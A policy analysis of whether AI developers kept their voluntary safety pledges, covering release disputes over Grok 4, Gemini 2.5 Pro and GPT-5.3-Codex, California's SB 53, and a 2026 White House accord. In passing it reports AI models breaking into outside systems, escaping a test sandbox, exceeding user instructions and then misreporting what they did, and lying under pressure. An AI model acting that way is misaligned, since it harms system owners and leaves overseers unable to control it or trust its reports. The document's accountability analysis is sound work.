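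### Do exceptions for rivals fit the Seoul text?

The Seoul commitments make no exception for competitors' actions. Whether a framework's clause about competitors is consistent with the commitments depends on where in the framework it appears.

A company can build the comparison into its threshold, as Meta did with "uniquely enable". This probably fits the wording of commitment II, since each company chooses its own thresholds and may base them on estimates of risk. A model that adds nothing to what criminals can already do arguably creates little extra risk. But the threshold then moves whenever a competitor releases something dangerous. The Seoul text also says outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is hard unless the company names the models it used for comparison.

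An exception that lowers safeguards after a model has crossed a threshold is harder to defend. The company has already decided that this level of risk is intolerable without adequate protection. Under commitment IV, it should then continue only if the remaining risk is below the threshold, and a competitor's recklessness does not reduce that risk. The Seoul text does allow the company to revise the threshold and publicly explain why. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came fairly close to this, since Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

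Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework fits the Seoul commitments least well. In it, Anthropic states what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low but declines to promise to stop if it can't meet that standard. It commits to delay only under certain conditions, which covers only part of what it promised in commitment IV. On the text alone, Anthropic still complies with the commitments to assess risks and report on them, but it now complies only nominally with the commitment to stop.

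On 30 November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is six weeks long, and the company may extend it in January if it is not satisfied with its progress (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

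Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long argued against a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that accompanied the announcement, he still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argues for slowing down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The six-week delay is good evidence that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its competitors. But Anthropic chose the delay and could end it early without breaking any clause in its policy that requires a pause.

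## Whether model releases followed the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic's pause went beyond anything its policy required. For most releases the question is more basic: did the company do what it had already promised in its framework? An assessor can check this in four steps:

1. Find the version of the framework in force on the release date, which the company may since have replaced.
2. List the tests, safeguards and reports it required.
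3. Compare that list with what the company published on the day and what it published later.
4. Read the accusation and the company's reply against those documents.

A company can fail to follow its own framework in three ways: it can publish a safety report after people start using the model, publish no report, or release a model that has crossed a risk threshold without the safeguards the framework requires at that level. The third is the most serious because it exposes people to the danger itself, rather than only leaving them uninformed about it. Crossing a threshold is not a breach if the required safeguards are in place.

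Dates usually settle whether a report was late, but accusations about thresholds are harder to settle. This is partly because companies word their commitments so vaguely that outsiders often can't determine whether a company has kept them, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns.

### xAI and Grok 4

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | xAI published a draft framework and promised an update within three months |
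| 9 July | xAI released Grok 4 without a system card |
| 17 July | Fortune reported the omission; xAI did not answer its questions |
| 20 August | Date on xAI's first card for Grok 4 and on its final framework |

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report for Grok 4 "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

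The draft framework required very little. xAI (2025) wrote it for models "not currently in development", and outsiders don't know whether work on Grok 4 had begun by February, so the draft may not have covered it. xAI also said only that it "may" publish test results. The Seoul text is a better standard for judging the missing card because it includes a promise of public reports.

xAI's draft framework suggested limits for Grok's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model exceeded the suggested limit on all five weapons and hacking tests that appear in both documents.

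| Test | Suggested limit in the draft | Earlier AI models | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hacking knowledge) | 50% | 55.3% | 79% |
| WMDP-Bio (bioweapons knowledge) | 65% | 82.2% | 87–88% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory problems) | 15% | 35.4% | 60–71% |
| BioLP-bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 20% | – | 44–47% |

This doesn't prove that xAI released Grok 4 even though it had crossed a threshold. The limits were placeholders, each written as "X%" with an example, and xAI planned to set the real ones later. xAI also ran these tests with Grok 4's safeguards removed, but it seems to have meant the limits to apply with safeguards on. Earlier models had already exceeded four of the five limits, so the limits make little sense as limits on raw ability. But xAI published no scores on these tests with the safeguards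 on, so outsiders can't show that Grok 4 met the limits either.

In its final framework, xAI (2025) dropped all five limits and set two others. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases, so it passed. xAI had already used 50% as an example in the draft, so it did not invent the limit to suit this result. The limit is still weak. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kinds of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

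Readers can't check the other limit from the card. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of a broad set of harmful requests, but gave no score for the restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI set no limit for cyberattacks and relied on the model's general refusal policy, because outside tests had found that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional.

The finding that xAI published its report late, by about six weeks, is firm. Whether Grok 4 crossed a threshold remains open.

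The delay mattered because xAI considered the model's biology skills its area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored far higher than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on the virology test. In August, xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, but the card covers the versions "now available" to customers. xAI had changed the model's instructions, which are among its main safeguards, in July after finding that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The August results therefore don't show how well the safeguards worked on 9 July.

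Microsoft, another signatory, offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers. Microsoft's *Grok 4* warns that the model was less aligned than others the company had evaluated and offered in the same way, and that it scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. xAI's own card gave customers a more favourable picture, though the two companies may have tested the model with different safeguards.

xAI has since published more. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) carries a date of 19 September, a month after the first card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes tests for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. An assessor should judge Grok 4.20 by the framework that xAI (2025) issued on 31 December to comply with a new Californian law, not by the August version. xAI (2026) replaced that framework in turn on 30 June.

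### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a safety report |
| 2 April | Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google published a short model card |
| 28 April | Google added results from its tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Late June | Google published a longer report |
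| 29 August | UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments |

Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", which would bring the model within even the strictest reading of the scope clause in the July 2023 White House commitments. That makes it hard for Google to argue that its promise of public reports did not cover the model. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* accused the company of breaking its word to the US government and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

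Google first defended the release by calling it experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, said in early April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production, according to TIME. But the public was already using the model, because Google had just opened it to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

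Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published 22 days after the model's release, listed tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results for them. The main safety limitations it named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

Google published the results on 28 April, 34 days after release. The 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels, the points at which Google says a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, as its framework required. The public had been using the model for more than a month before it learned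 of the warning.

It is less clear when Google ran these tests. In the April card, Google listed the framework tests among evaluations "held prior to release". It removed those words from the May edition and explained that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may have finished the new tests before 25 March, but neither card proves it.

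The lawmakers made their accusation five months after the release, in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Sixty parliamentarians had signed the letter when the campaign group published it, and the page now lists 63. They include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and relied mainly on Seoul commitment VIII, which covers the role of outsiders. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their testing.

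*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. The reply did not mention when the institute got access. Google told TIME that this happened only after the release, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release. Google also named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had not identified any of its outside testers in the April update.

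The first version of Google's card was "minimal", as the lawmakers said, but the expanded one ran to 17 pages and gave detailed results, so the description was a little unfair. Their claim about the outside testers was better supported.

Google clearly reported late. Calling the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments requires some interpretation, because the text sets no deadline for reports on individual models. The fairest finding is that Google complied nominally. It eventually published most of what it owed, but too late to help people decide whether to use the model at release.

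### OpenAI's late and missing reports

OpenAI's record is the most mixed of the three companies.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep Research | Released it without a safety report, then published one 22 days later |
| Spring 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Released it and said it would not publish a safety report |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Released it with a system card but disputed safeguards |
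| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Delayed parts of its development |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Released it with extra safeguards, having rated its cyber abilities "Critical" |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed that it would not release it |

OpenAI's safety report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, was clearly late. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before release. The delay was as long as the one before Google's first model card, but the lawmakers' letter was only about Google.

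OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were better on many benchmarks. For example, Google's May model card listed o3 at 83.3% and GPT-4.1 at 66.3% on a test of graduate-level science, with a similar gap on a programming test.

OpenAI did not publish the report, but it is doubtful that it had promised one. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and GPT-4.1 did not. The July 2023 White House commitments might still cover it, if "current industry frontier" means the frontier of July 2023. OpenAI's argument fits the wording of the commitments better than their purpose, because businesses and the public can use a second-best model just as widely as the best one.

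### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex was more serious because it concerned missing safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models' dangerous abilities, and the company promised not to release a model rated "High" until safeguards were in place (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

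OpenAI added safeguards against people misusing the model for hacking. But The Midas Project, the watchdog that tracked the Seoul frameworks, said OpenAI had left out other safeguards the framework required, which were meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, responded that the rule "doesn't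 look ambiguous to me".

Two points count against OpenAI even if its reading of the rule is right. It published its clarification with the model, when it already needed the narrower interpretation. It also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had High cyber abilities because it couldn't rule them out, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short on long-range autonomy, for which it also had no definitive test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

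This still doesn't establish a breach, because that depends on the meaning of a clause that OpenAI calls ambiguous and on a judgement about the model that outsiders can't repeat. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's systems. Some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put its protections against misaligned models in place for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which suggests that the models were running without protections OpenAI already had. The incident involved internal use, but OpenAI's rules cover that as well as releases.

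### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

OpenAI acted differently with its next major model, Astra. In August it paused some of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

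OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. As evidence, it reports that in tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it.

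Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, which was above a risk threshold. Seoul commitment IV allows this if safeguards bring the remaining risk back below the threshold, and OpenAI judged that they did. It limited advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring that stops the model if it seems to be acting without authorisation. In tests that used jailbreaks to get hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra did not try in any test.

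These figures are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and it is still unclear whether the safeguards are good enough. In the jailbreak tests, the model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving the other layers of protection to catch those requests. OpenAI published its safety overview on time, on the day of the release.

In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level. It stopped some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. Judging whether OpenAI kept the promise, if it still applied, requires knowing when the company concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI did not give that date.

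### The model OpenAI did not release

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour came at the end of that month. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the model could go beyond a user's instructions in these tests and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

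The decision was costly because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted in August that a slowdown could put them on different release schedules. It shows that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, which the reported rush to release GPT-4o had put in doubt.

The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI follows its written framework. The problems were with the model's alignment, whereas the Critical rating for Astra concerned its hacking abilities. A company can change an internal alignment standard without telling anyone, so outsiders can't predict from this decision how it would treat the next model. The case also doesn't settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier.

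### Cases that drew less attention

Counting accusations would be a poor way to compare companies, because campaigners don't always choose the one with the worst record. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies, but had focused on Google because its AI division has its headquarters in London.

Meta's model card for Llama 4, a leading model at the time, was about as short and limited as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Nolan, and safety researchers also criticised it. Meta had made the same promises as Google in 2023 and 2024. A sparse card published on time is better than a late one, but it complies only in name if it omits the results readers need to judge severe risks.

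Anthropic's closest parallel to the GPT-5.3-Codex case is Claude Opus 4.6. In the same month, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a research threshold, which the company dropped two weeks later. Anthropic published its reasoning, but like OpenAI, it was deciding for itself how to treat an ability that nobody can yet measure well.

Anthropic's November pause also reversed its public position. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safeguards were solid enough, according to Axios.

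For Amazon and Microsoft, an assessor should list every major model released since the companies published their frameworks in February 2025. The list should include each model's release date, the date of its first safety report, and any test result that reached a threshold. Microsoft needs a further check because it also sells access to other developers' models. It found Grok 4 less safe than its other offerings but still made the model available, with a warning. The assessor would have to find out whether Microsoft's framework required more than that warning.

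## Whether the pledges still apply, and what a checkable pledge needs

The 2023 and 2024 promises still apply, so an assessor can hold a 2026 release to them. No government has withdrawn either set, and the event that would end the White House commitments has not happened, although some of those commitments are now backed by law.

### When the White House commitments end

In the September 2023 White House text, the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" were in force. The July text had the same condition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

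The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether a rule on one subject ends one promise or all eight. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a law firm's note from 2023, mentioned the European Union's draft AI Act and China's new rules for generative AI, as well as the slow progress in Washington. If any country's rules counted, China's might have ended a promise made to the White House almost immediately. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the July announcement, suggests that the clause refers to American rules, because it promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

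President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the companies' commitments. The first fifteen companies had signed them before the order existed, and the order applied mainly to government agencies. If anything, revoking it strengthened the case that the commitments still apply, because it removed the closest thing to a federal replacement.

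Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and that Congress is deadlocked.

The Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks has passed, but nothing in the text ends the promises to assess risks, stay within thresholds and report to the public. The British government said in July 2025 that it expected companies to stand by them.

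### Anthropic's deleted page

In early 2025, soon after Trump revoked the order, Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project noticed the change. The deleted promises included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias and discrimination, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. A separate Biden-era pledge on AI-generated sexual images remained on the site.

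Anthropic responded that it remained committed to the promises, and People of Color in Tech (2025) reported the same assurance from co-founder Jack Clark. The deletion therefore removed some evidence without withdrawing the promise. The assurance is useful to an assessor because Anthropic gave it after the order was no longer in force.

Only some of the evidence is available again. Anthropic updated its transparency page in July 2026, and the page lists the related voluntary commitments under most subjects. Its sections on risk assessment, information sharing, cybersecurity and public reports list the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and two other pledges, but not the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues had praised an earlier version for showing which actions counted toward which promise. Readers now have to work that out themselves for the White House commitments.

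### Which promises became law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, turned parts of both sets of commitments into legal duties for the largest developers. The table shows roughly how far those duties extend.

| Promise | Legal duty | What is still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Seoul) | Publish one and follow it | A promise to stop if safeguards fail |
| Red-teaming | Assess catastrophic risks | Outside testing; tests for bias |
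| Information sharing | Report serious incidents to the state | Warning other companies |
| Model weight security | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | Any particular level of protection |
| Public reports | Publish a report with each new frontier model | Discussion of fairness and bias |
| Labelling | Separate laws in California and the EU | Marks that other companies' platforms can read |
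| Flaw reporting, research on societal risks, society's greatest challenges | None | Everything |

The fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic and xAI have published frameworks to comply with the law, and OpenAI has had to answer a complaint under it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia easily exceed the revenue threshold, but companies rarely publish how many operations they use in training. Inflection and Magic are probably too small. It is less clear whether these duties apply to signatories based abroad.

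The signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only partly overlap with Seoul's. The list the European Commission published in August 2025 included eight companies that had signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which calls for a framework. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the AI Act, which the code helps companies follow. The safety chapter applies only to models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so Cohere and IBM may have no obligations under it.

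A company under SB 53 could argue that, for weight security and public reports, these laws trigger the clause that ends the White House commitments. The argument is weak for the commitments as a whole, because a state law about catastrophic risk does not cover bounties, bias or most of the research promises. Even a company that won the argument would gain little, since state law would still require much of what it had promised the White House.

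Anthropic now has two frameworks, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 and uses to comply with SB 53. The compliance framework covers more dangers, including hacking, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which are among the thresholds Anthropic lists for its voluntary policy. A fine for breaking its own framework would presumably depend on the compliance document, so an assessor has to check both.

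### Enforcement so far

There is no public sign that California or the European Commission has fined a Seoul signatory under these rules. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before SB 53 took effect. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose afterward, but California's attorney general, who alone can seek the fines, would not say whether the office was investigating. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for any developer with enough revenue to meet the law's threshold.

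Private lawyers have moved faster. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer-fraud law when its models reached Hugging Face's systems. Duball reports that the complaint also cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot avoid liability by saying its models acted on their own. If the court accepts this argument, SB 53 could affect cases where nobody seeks a fine under it.

The Federal Trade Commission could in theory enforce the original promises. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that loose wording would not necessarily protect a company, because the commission considers the overall message an ordinary consumer would take from a statement. The commission has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis, though most were settled. No case over the White House commitments is publicly known.

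### Why pledges are loose, and how to tighten them

Loose wording has advantages, most obviously speed. The first seven companies took on their commitments immediately, while the executive order took three more months and Congress has still passed nothing comparable. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and use one approach in several countries. Softer wording can also attract more signatories, as the September 2023 text may have done.

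Against this, Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company look responsible when it has changed nothing. They recommend three improvements:

1. **Precision.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
2. **Targeting.** It should name the companies it applies to, or the part of the AI supply chain, so that nobody promises to protect model weights it doesn't have.
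3. **Public verification.** Companies should have to account for what they did. They could, for example, publish a report after six months that lists their actions on each commitment and separates new work from what they would have done anyway.

These changes would leave companies more flexibility than they seem to. A pledge can specify the goal and the evidence but leave the method to the company, which matters because this year's test may be useless next year. Wang and colleagues also found that a later set of voluntary White House commitments, the 2024 pledges against image-based sexual abuse, had adopted some of these ideas.

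The White House had three years of experience to draw on when it obtained a new set of promises in September 2026, so speed is a weaker excuse for any flaws in them than for flaws in the 2023 pledges.

### The 2026 accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four "layers" of controls and audits. The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force.

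| Layer | Date | What is precise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls on models | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Models must not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | A common standard; each company writes its own |
| 2. An internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | The team's task | The staff and powers it needs |
| 3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | The hiring date | A definition of independence; a date for finishing |
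| 4. An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Who receives the reports | A firm duty to meet by that date |

The accord's most checkable promise is in **Layer 1**, under which companies must keep their models from hacking or from entering technical systems "in unintended ways" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). One public incident is enough to show that a company's controls failed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the promise followed a series of such incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

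The layer's other requirements are looser. The controls must monitor models "around areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so each company can decide which other areas to cover. The January standards are internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards and publish none of them.

Layer 2 repeats a weakness of the 2023 White House commitments. It requires companies to "empower" an internal team, the same verb the White House used for trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues found the 2023 promise exceptionally hard to judge. A company could comply on paper by giving existing staff a new title.

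**Layer 3** is an advance on 2023, when companies promised outside red-teaming but didn't have to let anyone check their controls. But the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Controls can work as intended and still be too weak, so a clean audit would show little about whether the model was safe. In December the White House described the task more broadly, as monitoring "model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An assessor should find out which of these tasks each auditor's contract covers.

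**Layer 4** partly fills a gap that Ee and O'Brien found in the 2023 text, which did not require anyone to brief senior decision-makers on red-team results before a release. The committee will receive the auditors' reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. But nothing in the accord requires the company to wait for the committee before a release. The deadline is also the weakest of the five, because the company only aims to hold a meeting and would not break the pledge if the meeting never took place.

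The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it has six named signatories. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same four layers as OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which develop their own models and signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign.

The accord falls furthest short on public verification. The four layers are supposed to give the public confidence, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but the auditors report to the board, and the companies have to announce only their roadmaps. If the accord had included the six-month report that Wang and colleagues recommend, the first would be due at the end of March 2027.

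A checkable version of layer 3 could still be short. By 31 December, each company would name an evaluator with no financial stake in it. By 30 June, the evaluator would publish its main conclusions, including whether the controls caught the failures it tested for, and the company would list the changes it made in response. Secret details could go to the board or the government. The company could still choose the evaluator and design its own controls.

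The accord also covers less than the earlier sets. Its four layers omit labelling, bounties and bias, and they contain no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop if safeguards fail. It is stronger in one respect, because the 2023 commitments end when similar regulations take effect. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law, and it commits the companies to them whether or not that happens.

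### Who would enforce the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The task force took a harder tone in October, after Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But LaCasse points out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed the new dates.

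Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the move towards self-regulation as a positive step in many ways, but thought it left questions open (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside evaluators are not enough without standards for measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty on companies to fix the faults, and a clear division of responsibilities (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The accord divides responsibilities clearly and includes a voluntary commitment to fix faults. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, but it gives evaluators no channel for reporting to anyone outside the company.

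The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would go further by requiring leading developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it. If it passed, part of layer 3 would become law.

The Dumfries House Principles, announced in Britain in early December 2026, are much harder to check. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to ten principles, including that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stay under human control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

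### What the companies have delivered

The accord's first deadline is 31 December 2026, so no company is late yet. The dates are the main joint result so far, and they remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead on layer 3 because both already have agreements with outside evaluators. The accord is only partly responsible for their lead, since METR's work at Anthropic and Sam Altman's promise of embedded evaluators at OpenAI both came before the signing.

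Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are therefore a better test of whether the accord changes anything. METR's pilot with Google and Meta ended six months before the two companies signed the accord, and the US government's testing agreements with Google and xAI would not normally cover audits of a company's internal controls. None of the four is known to have appointed an auditor under the accord. In January, an assessor should check who each company's auditor is, what it has been asked to do and whether it has the right to publish, and should save a dated copy of each company's roadmap.
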